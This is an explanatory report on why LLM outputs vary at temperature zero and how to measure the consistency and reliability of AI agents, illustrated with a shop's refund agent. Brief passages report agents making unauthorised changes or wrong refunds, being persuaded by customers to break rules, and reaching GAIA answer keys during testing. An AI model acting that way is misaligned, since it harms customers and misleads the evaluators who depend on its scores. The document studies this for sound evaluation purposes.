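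Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish is mostly not why a language model's output varies. The cores run at the same time, so if a kernel adds each result as it arrives, the rounding will vary from run to run. This is a common explanation, and Yuan and colleagues describe the cause partly this way. Some GPU kernels do work like this, but the ones a model uses to produce text normally don't. The post demonstrates this with a short program that multiplies the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on a GPU and gets exactly the same answer each time.

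According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same outputs. An individual user gets varying outputs because the other requests to the server vary, and the user can't see or control them. If the cores' finishing order were the cause, even a private server with one user would give varying results. Changing the type of chip won't help, since servers that run on ordinary processors have the same problem.

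### The Thinking Machines experiment

To measure how much a model's output varies at temperature zero, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Since no text appeared more than 78 times, those 992 must have diverged from one another later. Counting distinct texts can exaggerate the problem, because it treats these two continuations as different even though Queens is part of New York City and both are true.

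The remedy is batch invariance, where a request's numerical result doesn't depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they always add numbers in the same order. For example, the new kernel always divides 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. A normal kernel might use four pieces of 250 or some other division, depending on the chip's spare capacity. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

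The new kernels were slower than the standard software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after some improvement. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into making the new kernels fast.

### Different hardware

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues tested a wider range of changes. They ran four small open-weight models at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems, using every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. All 12 set-ups should have produced the same answers.

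The largest differences came from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Across the 12 set-ups, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. Because these are standard deviations, the gaps between the best and worst set-ups were larger. The results are often quoted as "up to 9%" and "9,000 tokens", which can be mistaken for those gaps.

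A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is just under three problems. On MATH500, which has many more problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their text. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, varied by 1.71 points on AIME, and its answer length varied by about 211 tokens. Reasoning models vary more because they write far more tokens and their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied.

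Storing numbers more precisely removed most of the variation. With FP32, a format that has 23 binary digits after the point, compared with 7 in BF16, 2.2% of the MATH500 answers diverged. But FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

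They also argue that rounding adds to the variation between set-ups when the temperature is above zero, but their evidence for this is weaker. With 64 runs per AIME problem, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37). Much of the remaining variation at that temperature seems to come from random sampling, and taking more runs reduces the variation whatever its source.

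Batch-invariant kernels stop server load from changing the output on a given type of GPU, but as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out, their results still depend on the GPU's design. Even with these kernels, a service that spreads its requests over two generations of chip could give different answers to the same prompt.

### What is available in 2026

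People who run their own server can now turn on a deterministic mode in vLLM, a widely used serving program, with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists the models its developers have tested it on. SGLang, another serving program, has a similar mode, which made requests 34% slower on average in LMSYS's tests with the two faster attention kernels (attention is the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones).

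In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether these modes work. They took pairs of calculations that should give identical scores and compared the scores bit by bit. In some pairs the batch size differed, and in others the server split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes. They also compared text the model had just generated with the same text read back in as a prompt, and calculations done from scratch with ones that reused stored results. The last two comparisons matter for agents because each new prompt repeats the earlier steps, and the server may reuse its old calculations or redo them.

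| Software and mode | Attention kernel | Matches out of 784, Llama 3.1 8B | Matches out of 784, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | FlashAttention 3 | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 402 | 338 |
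| Vosti | Triton | 784 | 784 |

The modes did well on Llama and badly on Gemma 3, which is not on vLLM's list of checked models. Vosti, a program that Qin and colleagues built and partly verified by mathematical proof, matched every time, though it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. A failed comparison doesn't mean that a user would have seen a different reply, because a difference in the last digit of a score changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Still, the table is a good reason to test a deterministic mode with the agent's own model, kernel and kind of traffic.

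The loss of speed is the main obstacle to wider use of deterministic inference. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why people mostly use determinism for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work so that the kernels always receive a batch of the same shape. Most of the faster ordinary kernels then add numbers in the same order each time.

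Hosted services promise much less. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to users who fix the seed and keep everything else the same. Each reply carries a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when OpenAI alters the way it runs the model. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says this happens a few times a year. Replies may occasionally differ even when the codes match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's own service, says that some variation is "not uncommon" even with matching codes. OpenAI may also be withdrawing the seed setting. A user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

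### Measuring the variation in a particular agent

The shop can test how much its own model's output varies. It should start with single calls to the model, because in a full run the tools may also return different results.

1. Pin the model version, which means requesting a name that always refers to the same model. Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" includes a date for this purpose. By contrast, OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company changed the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 June 2026. Pinning doesn't last forever, because providers retire old models. With an open-weight model, the shop can keep its own copy of the weights.

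2. Log everything that could affect the output. This includes the full prompt, the model name, the sampling settings, the seed, the reasoning level and any fingerprint in the reply. On its own server, the shop should also record the software version, the number format, and the type and number of GPUs. Settings can change their effect without any change to the agent. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one way of setting the reasoning level for Claude 4.6 and newer models. After that date, it began to pass the setting on, so the same request could produce a different amount of reasoning.

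3. Save a complete prompt and send it repeatedly. A good choice is the point at which the refund agent has the order and the policy and has to decide what to do. The prompts must match character for character, so a clock time in the instructions would spoil the test. The requests should go out at both busy and quiet hours. On a private server, staff should mix them with other traffic, since requests sent one at a time may never reveal the effect of batch size. In 50 trials of this kind on SGLang, LMSYS found up to 18 distinct outputs for one prompt in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

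4. Count the distinct texts, and separately count the distinct actions. If 100 replies contain 60 different texts but every one requests a $40 refund, the variation is harmless at this step. If 3 of them ask for a photograph, the shop should find the first token at which those replies differ. A small test can miss a rare split. If 8 replies in 1,000 go a different way, as in the Feynman test, there is a 45% chance that 100 requests will show none of them.

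5. Decide whether determinism is worth its cost.

Exact repeatability would help the shop work out why the agent made a mistake. Suppose the agent refuses a refund that the shop owes. Staff only need the log to find out what happened, but to find out why, an engineer might want to delete a sentence from the instructions and see whether the refusal goes away. She can do this with two requests if the server is deterministic; otherwise, she has to send each version many times and compare how often the agent refuses.

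Companies that train models have a stronger reason to remove randomness, because reinforcement learning can go wrong when the software that generates the text and the software that adjusts the weights calculate slightly different probabilities. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, this mismatch caused the model's rewards to collapse partway through training. Removing the mismatch prevented the collapse, but so did a standard correction. Qin and colleagues note that DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the system that trains its V4 model.

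The shop would probably gain little from making runs identical for everyday refunds. It mainly needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, and it can estimate this from repeated runs that vary. Yuan and colleagues similarly advise researchers to run a model several times with random sampling, if they have the resources, and report the average with error bars. They recommend FP32 for researchers who have to rely on a single run at temperature zero.

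Determinism also wouldn't ensure that similar customers get similar treatment. Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same sampling state always get the same scores and tokens. This definition doesn't cover requests with different prompts, and they point out that a system can meet it and still produce wrong outputs. A customer who writes that the lid arrived "chipped" instead of "cracked" has sent a different prompt, so, as with the order in yen, the shop can't predict the reply from repeatability alone.

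## Measuring how much repeated runs differ

An average success rate may not show whether an agent fails on particular cases or at random. Suppose agent A always gets the same four out of five refund cases right and the fifth wrong, while agent B has an 80% chance of getting each case right. Both score about 80% when each case is run once, so telling them apart requires running the same cases repeatedly.

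### Setting up the test

The shop first chooses the tasks. If the forecast is about ordinary work, the shop should draw them at random from past cases, because hand-picked interesting cases would probably overstate how often the agent has trouble. The shop also writes down in advance what counts as success, such as a single $40 refund in the payment records and no other change.

An evaluator runs each task K times with the same model version, instructions, tools and settings. Before every run, a script restores the order database and resets the memory file so that one run can't affect the next. If the task involves a conversation, a second language model usually plays the customer. Its wording also varies between runs, so some of the measured variation comes from the simulated customer rather than the agent.

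For each run, the shop records the outcome shown in the payment records, the sequence of tool requests and the cost.

### Agreement on success and failure

Let p be the chance that a run of a particular task succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k, or "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed, which equals p^k. Testers average these figures over all the tasks.

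Programmers can use pass@k when automatic tests will pick out the one working program from ten attempts. A customer usually gets only one attempt, so *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k. Mehta notes in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had a pass^1 of 60% and a pass^8 of 25%. If it had had the same 60% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.6^8, or less than 2%. So GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which puts it somewhere between agents A and B.

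Testers therefore can't work out pass^k from the average success rate alone and have to estimate it for each task. If c out of n runs succeeded, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing 4/5 instead gives 0.512, and this shortcut is too high on average. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k).

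Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, using the task's observed success rate for p, and average the results over the tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed.

| Measure | Question it answers | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | How often does a run succeed? | 0.80 | 0.80 |
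| pass@5 | How often does at least one run in five succeed? | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | How often do all five runs succeed? | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | How far do runs of the same task agree? | 1.00 | 0.36 |

All of A's errors are consistent mistakes, so its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variation between runs, is zero.

An agent that fails every task has a pass^5 of 0 and an outcome consistency of 1, so the shop needs both figures. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, instead divides pass^3 by the average success rate, which gives 1 for agent A and 0.64 for agent B. SEATauBench uses a corrected version of the original retail and airline tasks, plus telecom tasks from a successor, τ²-bench. The latest version, τ³-bench, adds banking and spoken conversations. Scores from different versions aren't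 directly comparable.

Older figures for outcome consistency also need care, because an early preprint by Rabanser and colleagues calculated it wrongly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for their results, explains the mistake. A task with four successes in five runs has a variance of 0.16. The early formula increased this to 0.20, a common correction for small samples, and then divided by 0.16, the largest variance it allowed for at that success rate. This gave a consistency of 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the program replaced with 0. Every task with mixed results scored 0 in the same way, so the measure was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected formula gives this task 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, predates the correction.

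### How much five runs can show

Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate on a single task precisely. If all five succeed, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 48% to 100%. If four succeed, it is 28% to 99.5%. Agent B succeeds in all five runs on about a third of its tasks, and its results on those tasks look exactly like agent A's.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation in results more for some measures than for others. With 26 tasks and five runs of each, B's average success rate would be within about 7 points of 80% in 95 tests out of 100. Its pass^5 would be within about 18 points of 33% equally often. The range for pass^5 is wider because each task contributes only a single yes or no, for whether all five runs succeeded.

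A small K also raises outcome consistency. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, so the score cannot reach 0. Agent B would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent with a 50% chance on every task would score 0.20 instead of 0. A score from five runs is therefore not comparable with one from fifty. The Princeton team accepts this upward bias because it wants to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate what would happen over many more.

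Extra runs also can't replace extra tasks. Agent A's second run of a task always repeats its first, so the shop learns no more about next month's cases from 130 runs on 26 tasks than from 26 runs. If the shop picked the 26 tasks at random, its estimate of A's success rate would still be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. To better estimate how often the agent will succeed on new cases, the shop should add tasks. Extra runs are useful for checking whether the same cases keep failing.

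Running each task only once can give misleading results, even when there are many tasks. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, then repeatedly picked one run per question at random and ranked the models on those runs. In 29.3% of these selections, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs.

### Comparing actions and costs

Runs with the same outcome can take different routes to it. Suppose three runs of the kettle case go as follows:

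- Run 1: look up the order, check the policy, refund, email.
- Run 2: check the policy, look up the order, refund, email.
- Run 3: look up the order, check the policy, email.

Edit distance is one way to compare two runs. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Sequence consistency is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer run. Runs 1 and 2 are two replacements apart, so their consistency is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Runs 1 and 3 differ by one deletion, so their consistency is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

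The other way ignores the order of actions and compares how often each one occurs. Rabanser and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each run's mix of actions with the average of the two mixes. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when the runs have no actions in common. Runs 1 and 2 have the same mix, so their divergence is 0 and their consistency is 1. The consistency of runs 1 and 3 is 0.86. The tester averages each measure over every pair of runs of the same task, then over the tasks.

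By edit distance, run 3 is closer to run 1 than run 2 is, even though the customer in run 3 never got any money. Both measures weight every action equally. They help an auditor check whether the agent follows a consistent procedure, but the shop should separately count disagreements over the actions that matter, such as refunds. Neither score shows the step at which two runs diverge.

The usual measure of variation in cost is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. If four runs cost 2 cents and a fifth costs 7, the mean is 3 cents, the standard deviation is 2, and the CV is 0.67. Rabanser and colleagues average the CV over resources such as money, time and tool calls, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with exp(−CV), which gives 0.51 in this example. They count only successful runs, so that a run in which the agent gives up early isn't mistaken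 for an efficient one.

### Results for 15 models

The final version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team ran them on two sets of tasks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline tasks, simulated customers want to book, change or cancel flights. An earlier check had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

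The team ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Runs at temperature zero still vary because of factors such as server arithmetic. Reasoning models ran at their default settings, which may explain part of any difference between them and the other models.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. The team's overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give figures for two OpenAI models released about four months apart:

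| Measure on the 26 airline tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Consistency in cost | 0.811 | 0.840 |

Average success rose by 19 points, while outcome consistency rose by only 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from chance with 26 tasks. Consistency seems to depend more on the type of task than on the model. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency was 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on the other benchmark, GAIA, where the agent can search for an answer in far more ways.

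More accurate agents weren't always more consistent. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the most consistent agent scored 0.72 for consistency but answered only 34.7% of the questions correctly, while an agent that answered 74.7% correctly scored 0.63. This is partly because an agent gets a perfect score for outcome consistency on any question it always gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

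They also found that agents are more consistent in the kinds of action they take than in the order they take them, and call this "what but not when". In the tracker's combined results, which appear to be averages over the two benchmarks, all 15 agents fit the pattern, with scores of 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. The team takes this as a sign of unstable planning. However, some of the gap comes from the measures themselves, because two runs with the same mix of actions can order them differently, but any two runs with the same sequence must also have the same mix. In the refund example, a harmless swap of two lookups lowered the order score to 0.5.

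The team measured the agents' robustness by rerunning the tasks with three kinds of disturbance. For each kind, it divided the new success rate by the original one and capped the result at 1, so an agent that went from solving 80 tasks to solving 72 would score 0.90.

For the first disturbance, the testing program injected faults such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections into 20% of calls. Most agents scored close to 1, but the test may have been mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing program retries a faulty call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so errors would reach the agent on only about 2% of its calls. If a task took ten calls, about four runs in five would have no visible fault.

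The second disturbance changed the format of the data and tools without changing their meaning. For example, a departure time of 14:00 became 2:00 PM, and field names changed style. Most agents handled this well too, although the team notes that it tested only some of the changes that real systems go through.

For the third, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times the way people really type, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. This caused the most trouble, with the agents' combined scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. The drops were larger on GAIA, where reading a question differently can lead the agent to run a different search. The rewordings were supposed to keep every detail, but if one lost a detail, the agent's score would have fallen even if it handled the new wording well. GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 on the reworded airline tasks, compared with 0.872 for GPT-5.2, so this weakness may be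 shrinking for structured work.

**Safety.** The team had GPT-4o read the records of the airline runs and look for changes the customer hadn't authorised, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks, and cases where a customer had persuaded the agent to break the rules. The newest models broke these rules less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which is a concern for a shop whose agent handles refunds.

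The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. GPT-5.5 had no violations on 93.6% of tasks, and its violations had an average severity of 0.60 on a scale up to 1, so its score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.60 = 0.962. An agent that did something disastrous once in a hundred tasks and was otherwise perfect would score 0.99. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and advise a hard constraint against any decline in it.

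The paper acknowledges several limits. It used two benchmarks, with only one surrounding program for each, and another program might give different results. The safety scores rely on a language model's judgement, and the choice of measures is partly subjective. Temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra.

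An audit found that agents could reach the GAIA answers, either in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies of the questions. The final results come from a version of the test that removes the answers from the file and blocks common sites of this kind. Other studies that use repeated runs would benefit from the same check, since an agent that looks up the answer will be both accurate and consistent.

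Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* gives a similar impression of current models, though Toloka is a vendor reporting its own study. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did best of the 18 models tested on routine business tasks, with a pass^5 of 52%.

### The agent's own confidence

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They judged these ratings in three ways.

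Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of success. To measure it, testers group runs with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Discrimination is how reliably successes get higher confidence than failures. Testers measure it as the fraction of all success-failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It depends on both calibration and discrimination.

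Suppose three agents each handle ten refund cases and get eight right.

| Agent's stated confidence | Calibration error (0 is best) | Discrimination (1 is best) | Brier score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every case | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 80% on every case | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 90% on the eight it got right, 40% on the two it got wrong | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The second agent is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the shop decide which cases to check. The third is less well calibrated but much more useful, because staff can review everything below 50%.

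Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not much on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence barely helped to identify failures.

The models' stated confidence is scored as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, but GPT-5.5 also succeeded more often, which makes its results easier to forecast. Predicting GPT-5.5's average success rate, 79.5%, for every run would have scored 0.837, only slightly below the score for its stated confidence. Doing the same with GPT-5.2's average would have scored 0.761, well above the score for its stated confidence.

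The agents gave these figures after they had finished, so the figures don't help predict a run that hasn't started. They can help the shop decide which results to check, provided it holds the payments until someone has looked.

### Disagreement between runs as a warning sign

Mehta tested whether disagreement between repeated runs can also serve as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B each answered 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The agent had only three tools, which let it search for titles, fetch a text and give the answer.

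The temperature was 0.7, but at first Gemini produced identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs. The service seems not to have applied the temperature fully until Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. Without this change, Gemini would have appeared almost perfectly consistent.

When run ten times on the same question, the agents took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini and 4.2 with Llama. Success rates were 82–87%, depending on the model, on questions where the agents took one or two different sequences, and 41–65% where they took four or more.

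Hard questions could explain much of the link between disagreement and errors, since they may cause both. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link weakened but remained statistically significant for three of the models, and it disappeared for Claude. Disagreement still identified wrong answers better than stated confidence did. On 100 of the questions, with three of the models, its discrimination was 0.65–0.74, compared with 0.48–0.55 for stated confidence.

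Disagreement between runs was most useful for deciding which answers to accept. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points, because agents often made the same mistake each time. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% for single runs to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama. It also left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

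The shop could use this method for refunds, but it would have to stop each run at the refund request so that the customer isn't paid three times. It would then compare the three requests and pass the case to staff if the requests differed. This would roughly triple the cost of running the model.

Agreement between three runs is also weak evidence about what a fourth would do. Mehta gives a general bound on the gap between the agreement in a sample of runs and the true probability of the most common answer. With 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty, so the bound is practically useless for three runs. The evidence for the method is how well it worked on these questions, and it would need testing again on refund cases.

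A more serious limit is that an agent can be consistently wrong. Mehta classed 36 of the questions as hard because the four models' average success on them was below 40%. This gives 144 pairs of a model and a hard question. In 61 of these pairs, the agent took at most two different sequences of actions, and in 52 of those 61, its most common answer was marked wrong.

The questions were selected because the models did badly on them, so a high share of wrong answers is to be expected. According to the one person who checked them, about 30% of the 52 answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 of the 61 actually wrong. Each model gave consistent but wrong answers to 5.5–10% of all 200 questions. Filtering by agreement can't catch these cases, which would include the refund agent's treatment of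 the order in yen.

### Whether consistency is worth having

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. Some people doubt the need for these measures, because an agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from always succeeding.

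The objection has some force well before 100% accuracy, because an agent with an average success rate of a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% success, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues accept that very high accuracy would settle the matter. They say high-stakes work without supervision needs 99.9% to 99.999%, and they don't think agents built on language models are on course to reach that. They concede that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it continued to improve at a constant rate. They expect slower progress, because they think getting from 90% to 99% is about as hard as getting from 99% to 99.9%.

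Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be of little use. An agent that varies its approach may also get past an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed routine, and Mehta's results provide some evidence for this. In 69 cases, an agent took four or more different sequences on a hard question, and in 27 of those at least one of the ten runs found the right answer. Training an agent to be consistent could also make it less likely to discover better methods.

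Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each measure to suit their purpose or leave it out. For example, they suggest dropping consistency of actions for creative or open-ended work. This is sensible, but it makes the single overall reliability score less useful, since a particular user may not share the weights it depends on. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that agents could try out different strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan once deployed.

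The shop should care a great deal whether the refund agent reaches the same outcome across runs, because two customers with the same cracked kettle should get the same refund. It has less reason to care whether the agent checks the order or the policy first, unless an auditor has to follow the steps.

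## Tracing where runs of the same task diverge

Consistency scores measure how much runs differ, but they don't show where a difference began or whether it came from the model or the tools. The shop needs to know this to fix the right part. If identical kettles get different treatment because the policy tool returns different rules, changing the model's sampling temperature may not help.

### How one token changes a run

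Suppose the shop runs the kettle case twice, with the same starting database and the model's usual temperature.

1. Both runs start from the same prompt. In run 1 the model's output begins "I'll look up the order", and in run 2 it begins "Let me check the order". Both then request a lookup of the same order number, so the order tool returns the same record.
2. The model's output next requests the shop's policy and has to include a search phrase. The word "faulty" has a probability of 0.55 and "damaged" has 0.45. Run 1 draws "faulty" and run 2 draws "damaged".
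3. The policy tool searches the shop's rules for the phrase. In run 1 it returns the rule that allows refunds within 30 days. In run 2 it returns a rule on parcels damaged in delivery, which requires a photograph before any refund.
4. Every later prompt in that run contains the rule, so the model calculates every later probability from different text. An immediate refund request now has a probability of 0.96 in run 1 and 0.02 in run 2.
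5. Run 1 pays $40. Run 2 sends the customer an email asking for a photograph, and whatever she replies will enter the prompt too.

Before step 2, the chance of an immediate refund was about 54% (0.55 × 0.96 + 0.45 × 0.02). One word in that step changed it to either 96% or 2%.

The difference in wording at step 1 did no harm, because the order tool accepts only an order number and both runs gave the same one. The policy tool accepts free text, so changing one word could change its result. When examining an agent's parts, a forecaster can look for tools that accept free text, such as searches and command lines, because small differences are most likely to spread through them.

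### How early coding agents diverge

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model.

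Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs around the model. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that the team wrote. R2E-Gym has more features, and DeepSWE's developers used it to train DeepSWE. The team tested each pairing of model and scaffold at the model's usual temperature and at zero, and ran every task ten times. This produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

For each of the 12 set-ups, the best and worst of the ten runs through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE on nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% at its usual temperature. A new version of an agent that scores two or three points higher in a single run may therefore be no better than the old one. The team calculates that, with typical variation, detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent through the benchmark, and detecting a 1-point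 improvement takes 36.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation. It lowered DeepSWE's average score on nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4% but barely changed Devstral-2's.

The team then compared pairs of runs to find the first token that differed after the shared prompt. For DeepSWE on nano-agent, the median was token 5, about 0.5% of the way through the run. At temperature zero it was token 56. For Qwen3-32B, the median was token 9 at the usual temperature and token 32 at zero.

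Any agent that writes freely will diverge early, and the two runs may differ only in how they phrase the same thought. If two runs have a 13% chance of drawing different words at each token, half of all pairs will have diverged by token 5, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. The point of divergence is also a small percentage of the run partly because the runs are long.

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example where they think an early difference mattered. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero had to add a feature to the part of Django, a web framework, that splits long lists into pages. Their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, went on to read more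 of the code and succeeded.

The example shows how a change of wording can lead to a different tool request, but it is weaker evidence that the wording determined the outcome. Both runs found the right file, and the first failed later, when it inserted the code. Another run with the same narrow search might have succeeded. Testing this would require restarting both runs many times from token 94.

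### Different tools or different inputs

Two runs can call different tools, or call the same tools with different inputs. Yagubyan (2026) measured the two kinds of difference separately in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all released in 2024 or 2025, each did 19 office tasks ten times, giving 1,140 runs. A typical task was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. The ten tools were simulated and always gave the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models, which ran at a temperature of 1.

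Yagubyan compared the order of tools using a score based on edit distance, like the one in the previous section. To compare inputs at a step, he divided the number of inputs that two runs shared by the number of distinct inputs across both. If two runs create a calendar event with the same date and time but different titles, they share two of four distinct inputs, which gives a score of 0.5.

The average score was 0.87 for the tools and their order, but only 0.69 for the inputs. When the tool score was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. The input score had no significant relationship with success.

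The shop would be wrong to ignore differences in inputs because of this result. Yagubyan's input score counts "Alice" and "alice" as different even where the tool treats them as the same, so it includes a lot of harmless variation. His test of correctness also marks a run wrong if it misses a required tool, so the link between tools and success is partly a result of how the test defines success. Task difficulty may also explain part of the link, as with Mehta's results.

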